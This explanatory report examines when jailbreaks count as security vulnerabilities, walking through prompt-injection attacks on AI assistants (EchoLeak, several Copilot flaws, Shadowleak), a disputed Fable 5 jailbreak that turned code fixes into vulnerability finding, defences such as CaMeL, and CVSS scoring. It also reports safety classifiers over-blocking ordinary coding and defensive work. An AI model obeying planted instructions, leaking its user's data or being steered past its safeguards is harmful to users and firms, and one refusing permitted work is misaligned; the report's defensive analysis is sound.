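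### The case for releasing weights anyway

People who support open release value some of the properties that make open models hard to control. AISI notes that users can run an open-weight model privately and adapt it to their own work, and that the provider can't change or withdraw it. Outsiders can also inspect the model directly, which some safety research requires. Sirisha Rambhatla helped build TamperBench, which showed how weak the safeguards of open models are, but she calls such models "essential to AI research and accountability" in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

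Open weights also let a hospital with its own copy of a model fix a jailbreak without waiting for a vendor, by retraining the model and testing the result itself. Defenders can use the models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems like the one that stopped that attack could stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

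The most important argument for release decisions is that an open model adds little danger if closed models already offer the same help. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) suggests in its report on open models that open weights could increase the risk from weapons, partly by helping people who can't get the same help from closed models, either because those models lack the ability or because the people can't jailbreak them. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak for the closed model Grok 4.5 cost only $58 to find, so an open model no more capable than Grok 4.5 would have added little danger.

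*The Open-Weight Paradox* extends this argument to altered models. Many companies let customers train closed models on their own examples, and researchers have used such training to remove refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, as well as from the open model Llama 2. Restricting open weights would not close that route. But a company that sells training can screen the examples, monitor how customers use the resulting model and shut the service down. Hossain and colleagues point out that customers sometimes get past the screening, but they have to keep doing so while the company can monitor them.

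The comparison with closed models also has to remain true for as long as copies of the open model exist. If SpaceXAI fixes Grok's safeguards next month, an open model that added almost no danger at release becomes the easiest place to get help with a weapon, and its developer can't recall the copies.

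## When does a jailbroken agent become a security breach?

A jailbroken agent can do damage itself, because it acts through tools such as email, files and code, often with permissions that belong to someone else. A jailbroken chatbot only produces text, which somebody has to act on before it hurts anyone. People who disagree about the toxic synthesis mostly agree that an agent leaking other people's data is a security breach. Even NVIDIA and Bargury, who don't treat a successful jailbreak as a flaw in the model, accept that the application or agent built around the model can be at fault. If a stranger can get an agent to send him a customer's email, confidentiality is lost as clearly as it was with Quillbook's invoices.

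### The confused deputy

"Privilege escalation" means gaining permissions that a system should have withheld, as when a bug gives an ordinary employee an administrator's powers. An attacker can get much the same result through a "confused deputy", a program that already has the permissions and is tricked into using them on the attacker's behalf.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the original case. Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers, let customers run a compiler, a program that turns written code into something a computer can execute. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so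 the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy had trouble saying who was to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first and became wrong only when the programmers gave the compiler permission to write in that directory. Something similar happens when a company connects a language model to a mailbox. A model that follows instructions in whatever it reads can't leak anyone's mail without tools, but the same behavior becomes dangerous once it has them, even though nobody has changed the model.

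Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters" and couldn't separate the authority it got from each. An email assistant has the same problem whenever it reads a stranger's message.

### One request, three systems

Suppose someone writes a request asking for the salaries of everyone in a firm's finance department to be sent to a private email address. The wording gets past the safeguards of any system that receives it.

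Dana, who works in the firm's sales team, types the jailbreak into a public chatbot that has no tools. The chatbot makes up salaries, or perhaps writes a convincing message she could use to trick the payroll office. She has got round the developer's rules, but she hasn't seen anything the firm keeps from her. Any harm comes later, if someone in payroll falls for the message.

Dana then tries an assistant that can read and send her mail. It finds only the salaries mentioned in messages she could have opened herself, so she still hasn't exceeded her permissions, although sending them out may break the firm's rules. But if a stranger emails Dana the same text and the assistant obeys it, the assistant uses her permissions to show the stranger part of her mailbox, which the stranger had no permission to read. This attack is a prompt injection, and the assistant is a confused deputy.

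Finally, the firm sets up an agent to answer questions from every department. It gives the agent one account that can read the whole payroll database, and instructs it to discuss salaries only with payroll staff. Dana types the request, perhaps in the same words she typed into the public chatbot. The agent ignores its instruction and gives her the list. She has used the agent's permissions to exceed her own, so an ordinary jailbreak has become privilege escalation, even though no stranger is involved and nobody has planted any text.

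The firm could have prevented this by making the agent look things up through Dana's own account. The database would then have rejected the request whatever the model did. David C of the NCSC recommends this kind of limit. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, works roughly this way, since it can read what its user can read. That limits what an employee gains by jailbreaking it, but it doesn't protect the employee from a stranger.

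Agents with their own wide access already exist. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* describes a test in which the security company Zenity copied the design of an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Microsoft's tools. Zenity emailed planted instructions to the copy, which replied with customer records. The sender didn't need an account at the firm and didn't have to trick an employee.

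### EchoLeak

The clearest case in a real product is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak* from Aim's account. The attacker is an outsider who can only send an employee an email. The email reads like a normal business request but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks a work question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and follows the instructions. It writes confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software automatically contacts that address to load an image, which sends the details to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything.

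Three safeguards failed. Microsoft's classifier for catching planted instructions missed the email because its wording seemed to address a human reader. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers didn't recognise one way of writing such links. Microsoft also allowed images to load only from a list of approved sites, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a page from anywhere on request. Only the classifier's failure had much to do with AI. Web developers have made mistakes like the other two for decades.

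An attacker using EchoLeak could have obtained anything Copilot could read for the victim, including emails, files and chat messages. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed it on 11 June. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system". That seems overstated, since only researchers are known to have used it to extract data, and Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

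Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10, whereas the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, scored it at 7.5. Unlike NVD, Microsoft counted a small loss of integrity and judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component to resources protected separately (GCVE, 2025). Both rated EchoLeak as a serious vulnerability, but they disagreed about whether it had crossed a boundary as the scoring system defines it.

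### Three more Copilot flaws

In 2026, Microsoft published CVE identifiers for at least three more ways to make Copilot leak its user's data.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger found CVE-2026-24299 and describes it in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. In his demonstration, the victim opened a shared Word document and typed "hi there" to Copilot. Instructions in the document made Copilot find a particular email and send its contents out. He also planted instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, so that it would leak any password the victim pasted into a later, unrelated conversation. Microsoft's documentation said in April 2026 that changes to this memory left no entry in its audit logs, so a firm investigating such an attack would have had little evidence.

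Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that used a link to a genuine Microsoft address with instructions inside it. One click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox, where it could find information such as security codes for other accounts. Microsoft had a safeguard that neutralised images in Copilot's answers, but it ran only once the answer was complete. By then, the victim's browser had requested the image and given away the data.

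Varonis found CoSnitch partly by questioning Copilot itself. CoSnitch is the flaw in the consumer version of Copilot that also let a web page alter Copilot's permanent memory of a victim. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that the researchers asked Copilot why it couldn't run a request without the user pressing a key. Copilot answered that this was impossible, and the researchers used each refusal to form another question. While explaining the protections, Copilot mentioned an undocumented setting that let a request run without a keypress.

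| Flaw | What the victim did | How the data left | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Image request, relayed by Microsoft Teams | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from NVD |
| CVE-2026-24299 | Used Copilot in a shared document | Request for a font | 5.3 |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Clicked a link | Image request, relayed by Bing | 6.5 |
| CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) | Clicked a link | Copilot's own tool for reading web pages | 8.8 |

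The score for Rehberger's flaw comes from *CVE-2026-24299* (2026), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. That score is the lowest in the table, although the victim didn't have to click on a suspicious link.

Other companies' products have the same weakness. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Shadowleak, in which hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's research agent search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an attacker's website. The request came from the agent's servers, so it might have left no trace on the network of the victim's employer. A researcher reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

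### Microsoft's test applied

All four Copilot flaws let an attacker obtain somebody else's data, so they easily pass Microsoft's test for a vulnerability, which Russell's findings failed. Microsoft seems to have been stricter than its published scale requires. SearchLeak and CoSnitch both need a click, which would normally make them "Important", but Microsoft rated both "Critical" in its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) and its advisory on CoSnitch. Microsoft describes the scale as a guideline, so the higher ratings don't contradict it.

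CoSnitch also shows a weakness in sorting reports by who gets hurt. When the researchers got Copilot to explain its own protections, they were in their own session and harmed nobody. Microsoft might well have dismissed a report of this conversation, as it dismissed Russell's extraction of the system prompt, yet the conversation led to a flaw that exposed other people's mail. A company that dismisses every report affecting only the attacker may miss the first part of an attack on other users.

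### What the fixes changed

Willison calls the combination behind these leaks the "lethal trifecta": an AI system has access to private data, reads text that a stranger could have written, and can send data out. An attacker needs all three. Copilot has the first two by design, since people use it to search their files and read their mail. Rehberger therefore thinks companies can realistically control only the third, and says most fixes target it.

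Microsoft's own account of its defences supports Bargury. The company distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as training a model to ignore planted instructions, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack can't work. It uses deterministic defences to block known ways of sending data out. A rule that Copilot's answers can never load an image from an outside server would be deterministic, which is what Bargury calls a hard boundary.

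This kind of fix is much closer to Quillbook's patch than a retrained classifier is, because a programmer can read the rule and a tester can check whether the data still gets out. But the model is as easy to manipulate as before, so the next researcher only has to find another way to get data out. The table shows four such routes in about eighteen months. A deterministic rule is also only as good as its list of approved sites, and Rehberger found that these lists were long, differed between the places where Copilot runs, and included addresses that Microsoft's customers could control.

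Rehberger says Google and OpenAI apply a tighter rule, using their search indexes to decide which web addresses an agent may open on its own. An address that contains a freshly stolen password won't be in the index, so the agent can't visit it. He thinks this limits large thefts and that Microsoft should adopt it, but he doesn't consider it a complete solution because an attacker can still leak small amounts of data.

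Some fixes target the persuasion itself. Rehberger suspects that Microsoft addressed the attacks on Copilot's memory with extra training and filtering, partly because a document he had used in one attack no longer worked when he retried it. Microsoft probably also used a filter to fix the agent that Zenity tested. The fix stopped the reported attack, but Zenity warned that a differently worded one could still succeed.

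Customers can't easily tell which kind of fix they have received. The advisories for SearchLeak and CoSnitch say that Microsoft has "fully mitigated" the flaw and that users need to do nothing, but don't explain what changed. A firm can be fairly confident that the same attack route won't work again if Microsoft blocked a route for leaking data, but should expect somebody to get past a retrained filter.

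### Designing for a model that attackers can fool

A developer can also limit what an attacker gains by fooling the model. One way is least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises mail needs to read messages but not send them, and it probably doesn't need access to the payroll folder. Microsoft lets firms label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them. Each restriction makes the assistant a little less useful, which is presumably why many firms don't apply more of them.

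Another option is to require human approval. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to press the button that sends it. This works well for rare and visible actions. It does less for an agent that takes hundreds of small steps, since few people would read every request before approving it. In EchoLeak, the employee only saw Copilot answer a question, so approval wouldn't have stopped the attack unless someone had thought to require it before loading an image.

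The most ambitious approach keeps untrusted text from influencing what an agent decides to do. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools.

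Suppose Dana asks her agent to send meeting minutes to the client who emailed her this morning. The privileged model writes a plan to find the email, extract the client's address, attach the minutes and send them. If the email contains an instruction to forward Dana's whole mailbox, it may affect the quarantined model's output, but that model can't add a step to the plan.

An attacker could still corrupt the data that the plan uses, for example by getting the quarantined model to extract the wrong address. CaMeL therefore labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Before the agent uses a tool, ordinary software compares the labels with a set of policies and allows or denies the action. If the minutes are only for Dana's firm and the client, the software won't let the agent send them to a stranger. The labels are called capabilities. The term comes from the same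 tradition as Hardy's remedy for the compiler, which was to tie each permission to a specific file and purpose so that a program couldn't mix them up.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents that use tools, with about the same task performance. Most filters do much worse against determined attackers. CaMeL's protection comes from the system's structure rather than the model's judgement, but it requires people to write the policies and label data correctly, which may be difficult in a firm with thousands of loosely organised documents. The quarantined model can still write a misleading summary, because showing that summary to the user breaks no rule about where data may go.

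CaMeL also treats the user's request as trustworthy, so it isn't designed to stop a user who jailbreaks the agent. It could still help stop Dana's attempt on the payroll database. If the salaries were labeled as readable only by payroll staff, the software wouldn't show them to her even after she had jailbroken the model.

### The authorisation rule and its hard cases

These cases suggest that a jailbreak is a vulnerability when it crosses an authorisation boundary by giving somebody data or powers that the system should have denied them. This rule is more precise than a content policy, because a tester can compare what Dana received with what her account may open, and doesn't need a chemist to decide how bad it is. It is also slightly broader than the wording of Microsoft's scale, which refers to another *user's* data. If Dana got the firm's unpublished financial accounts from the agent,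 she would have crossed a boundary even though they don't belong to any particular user.

The rule is harder to apply when an agent misuses authority that its user really has. In CoSnitch, the victim had given Copilot permission to read their Gmail, and Varonis stresses that Gmail itself worked properly. Copilot stayed within the victim's permissions, but it was following instructions from an attacker who had no right to read that mail. This is a confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using authority that they lack themselves. The rule therefore has to take into account who gave the instruction as well as whose permissions the agent used.

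Sometimes the user is the one who jailbreaks the agent. Suppose Dana's firm lets her email customers and gives her an agent instructed never to offer discounts above 20%. She jailbreaks it into emailing a customer an offer of 50%. She could have sent the same email herself, so the jailbreak gave her no new power, and the rule doesn't count it as a vulnerability. That seems right, because the firm can deal with her as it would have if she had written the email. If the firm's ordering system blocked large discounts for everyone except the agent, the same jailbreak would be privilege escalation.

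There may also be no attacker. If Dana asks the agent to tidy her mailbox and it deletes her contracts, it has used her authority badly, but nobody has exploited anything. The developer should still hear about it, but as a malfunction rather than a security breach.

An attack on outsiders by a willing user is more troubling. Suppose a subscriber jailbreaks a coding agent and tells it to break into a hospital's network, and the agent copies the patient records. The agent has crossed the hospital's authorisation boundary. If it got in through a bug in the hospital's server software, that bug should get the CVE identifier. The agent's developer lost no data, and the developer's other customers are unharmed. Similarly, people don't say a password-cracking program has a vulnerability just because a thief used it successfully.

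However, the agent's developer trained it to refuse such requests and may have added classifiers to enforce the refusal, whereas people who write password crackers don't usually promise to keep thieves from using them. This revives the old disagreement about whether such a restriction is a security policy. The stakes are higher here because the agent has carried out the attack rather than just described it.

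Widening the rule to cover any boundary a jailbroken agent crosses, including other people's, would make the hospital attack count. Instructions for a chemical weapon still wouldn't count, although they might kill more people. The label would also depend on facts the developer often can't see. If the hospital had hired the subscriber to test its defences, the same jailbreak and commands would have crossed no boundary.

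The narrower rule is therefore easier to apply, but it doesn't pick out the most dangerous jailbreaks. No one has reported that the universal jailbreak AISI found for GPT-5.5 exposed another customer's data or gave AISI extra permissions on OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI still updated its safeguards in response.

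## How did one disputed jailbreak take a model off the market?

In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went offline for about two and a half weeks because the US government considered a jailbreak a national security threat, though Anthropic considered it minor. Nobody has reported that the jailbreak exposed a customer's data or gave anyone extra permissions, so it wouldn't be a vulnerability under the narrower authorisation rule. It still drew a harsher official response than most software vulnerabilities do.

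### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two are the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too good at hacking for public release, so Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to keep those abilities from its users.

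Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Accounts differ on who started this. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) adds that at least five other companies, which it doesn't name, also called officials.

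On 12 June, officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A company source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as exporting it, even within the United States, so the directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

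Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that Anthropic wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, while CAISI, the government's AI standards centre, and the National Security Agency (NSA) thought its changes weren't good enough. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

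### What the jailbreak produced

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the most detailed outside description. Anthropic had privately sent the researchers' report to the security company's founder, Katie Moussouris. She says the researchers used open-source programs whose vulnerabilities were already in the CVE catalogue, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. Through several manual steps, the researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs to learn where the flaws are.

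Anthropic says the technique identified a number of vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Its first account, the *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, described only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention an exploit.

Anthropic then checked whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

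This is good evidence that the output in Amazon's report gave attackers very little they couldn't already get. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the report. The comparison also covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers used, so it doesn't rule out that the technique could unlock more dangerous abilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't report any attempt to use the technique on harder code.

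### Inside the safety margin

Anthropic's main argument depends on how it designed the classifiers. In July, Anthropic published the categories it uses for cybersecurity requests.

| Kind of request | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block |
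| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

"Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders. The safety margin is the set of requests that Anthropic blocks but would rather allow, mostly low-risk ones and some benign ones. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

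Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far past this margin they reach. A minor jailbreak gets answers that the margin would have blocked, and sometimes answers to more ambiguous requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, which Anthropic usually considers low to moderate in severity. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour.

Suppose somebody wants to attack firms that use the billing program Quillbook. With a minor jailbreak, Fable 5 might point out a missing invoice check, which a weaker model would also notice. With a narrow harmful jailbreak, it might give the attacker a working exploit for one difficult kind of flaw. With a universal jailbreak, it would help at nearly every stage of a break-in, against Quillbook or any other target. Anthropic said on 30 June that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor, and that nobody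 had found a universal one. FAR.AI didn't find one in its July tests either.

The "minor" label suits the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report better than it suits the exploit demonstration. Anthropic's list puts exploit development under high-risk dual use, and the company says it blocks automatic exploit generation. The demonstration probably didn't help anyone much, since Haiku 4.5 can write it too, but it got past classifiers that were built to stop that kind of output.

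Moussouris denies that the technique was a bypass at all. Anthropic's list partly supports her, since it classes fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign. However, Fable 5 had refused to look for the flaws and then, in effect, looked for them.

Anthropic hasn't used the word "jailbreak" consistently. When another researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, the company told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. Amazon's finding wouldn't meet that definition, yet Anthropic later discussed it as a minor jailbreak.

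### The administration's account

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former AI and crypto czar, gave the fullest public defence of the decision in a post on X on 13 June, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. According to Sacks, a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted had reported a jailbreak, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the problem. He thought it was hard to deny that a bypass was serious if it let people operate a cyberweapon, and he said that Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

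Officials apparently checked Amazon's claims. A White House official told Politico that they had run the findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof" (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, according to S&P Global.

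The administration's best argument comes from Anthropic's own description of the model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model", and Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards. A failure in those safeguards could therefore matter more than the same failure in a weaker model. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set.

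The two sides mostly agree that Anthropic declined to withdraw the model. In three calls with officials, Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and much less risky than a broad jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened".

Officials and Anthropic disagree about how much chance the company had to respond. Officials say they pleaded with the company for hours, while a person close to Anthropic said officials first asked for Amodei around noon. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence and that the directive gave no specifics. If the company's account of a 90-minute deadline is right, fixing the problem was not a realistic alternative to withdrawing the model, because nobody can retrain and test a classifier that quickly.

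Officials may have had other reasons. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release. Anthropic had told officials it was adding about 50 organisations to the 111 they had approved for Mythos access, and officials suspected one of the additions of having ties to China.

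Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over the military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection, and the public evidence doesn't show one. Still, the government had several grievances against the company, so its response isn't reliable evidence of how governments treat jailbreaks.

### The reviewer and the open letter

Moussouris helped write the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, created the Pentagon's first bug bounty and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She argued that the behaviour in Amazon's report "cannot meaningfully be fixed", because defenders need a model that can repair code, explain why a repair matters and write tests for it, and blocking this for attackers would also block it for defenders.

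She also opposed the controls on broader grounds. In 2013, an international export agreement added rules on "intrusion software" so loosely worded that they covered ordinary vulnerability disclosure, and she spent years helping to renegotiate them. She expected controls on AI models to hurt defenders in the same way without slowing attackers.

Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, which limits the weight of her judgement, although the company wasn't paying her, according to an interview in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026). The administration distrusted her because of her politics. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) cites an Axios report that officials considered her a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to involve her may have made matters worse. Her politics have no bearing on whether she described the technique correctly, and her description is broadly consistent with Anthropic's.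 But she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so her account is weak support for either side.

On 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had nearly 150 signatories two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5, Kimi and older Claude models could review code in much the same way.

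The signatories know how security teams use these models, so the letter is good evidence of what defenders lost. It is weaker evidence about the jailbreak because, according to Moussouris, her colleagues who signed hadn't read Amazon's report. The letter's phrase "not uniquely good" is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model. Anthropic argued in its defense that the jailbreak hadn't reached the model's exceptional abilities, but the letter suggested that those abilities weren't so exceptional.

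### What nobody published

Nobody appears to have published Amazon's report, the NSA's assessment of it or any evidence that a Chinese group had access to Mythos. The Commerce Department didn't release its letter at the time, though Bloomberg obtained a copy. Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* says the government published no order or rule specific to the models and hasn't disclosed how much evidence it required or how a company could appeal. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress never designed those powers for AI systems that the public can access online.

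Coordinated disclosure normally ends the secrecy once there is a fix, but in this case the secrecy continued. Newspapers had explained the technique within three days of the shutdown, which weakened the safety case for secrecy. The unreleased documents would mainly help people judge whether the government had overreacted.

### The repair and who paid for it

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's post is the only public source for that verdict. The verdict doesn't necessarily contradict the US official who said CAISI had rejected the first changes, because strong safeguards can still miss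 one technique.

The replacement model is an odd choice, because Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's comparison. A user whose request triggers the new classifier may get roughly the same help from the older model. The fix adds real protection only against flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't, and by Anthropic's account, Amazon's report contained no such flaws.

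Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris said she had predicted this. She was right that the fix would hinder defenders, though wrong that the behaviour couldn't be fixed, in the limited sense that a classifier now stops the reported technique. Security teams with access to Mythos 5 can avoid the blocks, but she pointed out that most organisations will never qualify for it, including those that need the most help.

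Anthropic has since loosened some of Fable 5's other safeguards. Since August, the model has blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, though it still refuses riskier work in fields such as virology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

The cyber safeguards still measurably lowered performance in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, notes that the cyber safeguards caused this gap on tasks unrelated to hacking. He also reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

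### Precaution or overreaction?

Anthropic concluded that the industry needs an agreed way to judge jailbreaks. Without one, it argued, the government had recalled a product with hundreds of millions of users over a finding that any competitor's model might also produce. If every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a frontier model, since testers find narrow jailbreaks in all of them. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and promised the government earlier access to new models and faster notice of serious jailbreaks.

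The administration concluded that it should be involved sooner. An official told Axios that any future model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. Another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". Stamos thought the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might now tell the government less about their models.

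People who find jailbreaks might also become more reluctant to report them. Amazon's researchers followed coordinated disclosure and told the maker promptly, but the model was offline the day after Amazon's chief executive mentioned the finding to officials. Researchers who want a jailbreak fixed, but don't want the product withdrawn, now have a reason to keep quiet. The episode also gives any company that wants to hurt a competitor a reason to report a jailbreak to the government.

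The underlying disagreement was about what to measure. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced, some easy bugs and one demonstration, while officials judged it by what the model behind the safeguards could do if the technique worked more broadly. On 12 June, the officials' approach was a reasonable basis for a short pause, because a few days offline would have done much less harm than a wave of attacks on banks, and it wasn't yet clear how far the technique went. It doesn't explain the 90-minute deadline or the ban on users in allied countries. It also became a weaker reason for the pause as Anthropic and the government's experts had more time to test the technique on harder code.

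## How should the seriousness of a jailbreak be graded?

A developer that receives fifty jailbreak reports in a week has to decide which one to fix first, and officials who hear about a jailbreak have to decide whether to act. For ordinary bugs, security teams base such decisions partly on CVSS, which scores severity from 0 to 10. CVSS works badly for jailbreaks because the model's output doesn't affect the score. Several groups have proposed scales that include the output, but they disagree about what makes a jailbreak serious.

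### Scoring one jailbreak with CVSS

In version 3.1 of CVSS, which many companies still use, the scorer rates a bug's effect on confidentiality ($C$), integrity ($I$) and availability ($A$). Each counts as 0 for no effect, 0.22 for a low one and 0.56 for a high one. If the damage stays within the component that has the bug, which CVSS calls unchanged scope, the impact is

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \bigl(1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\bigr)$$

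The scorer also works out how easy the attack is:

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

The four factors stand for where the attacker can launch the attack from, how complicated the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another user has to take some action. Easier attacks get larger numbers. If the impact is zero, the score is 0.0. Otherwise the scorer adds impact and exploitability, caps the total at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place.

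Suppose a free chatbot answers anyone who opens its web page, and somebody finds a jailbreak for it. The attack works over the internet (0.85), is not complicated (0.77), and needs no privileges (0.85) and no help from another user (0.85), so its exploitability is about 3.89. One scorer finds no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, so the impact is zero and the jailbreak scores 0.0. Another argues that the model has produced output its developer didn't authorise, which is a small loss of integrity. The impact is then $6.42 \times 0.22$, or about 1.41, and the jailbreak scores 5.3, which is "medium" in CVSS.

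Neither scorer had to read what the model wrote. One would give 0.0 and the other 5.3 to any jailbreak, whether it produced a rude limerick or a working synthesis of a nerve agent. The two scores differ only because of the old disagreement about whether breaking a content rule is a security failure.

The newer version 4.0 has the same problem. Its specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, describes the base metrics as characteristics of the vulnerability itself that stay constant over time and across users' environments. Scorers can record a danger to people's safety in a supplementary field, but this doesn't change the score.

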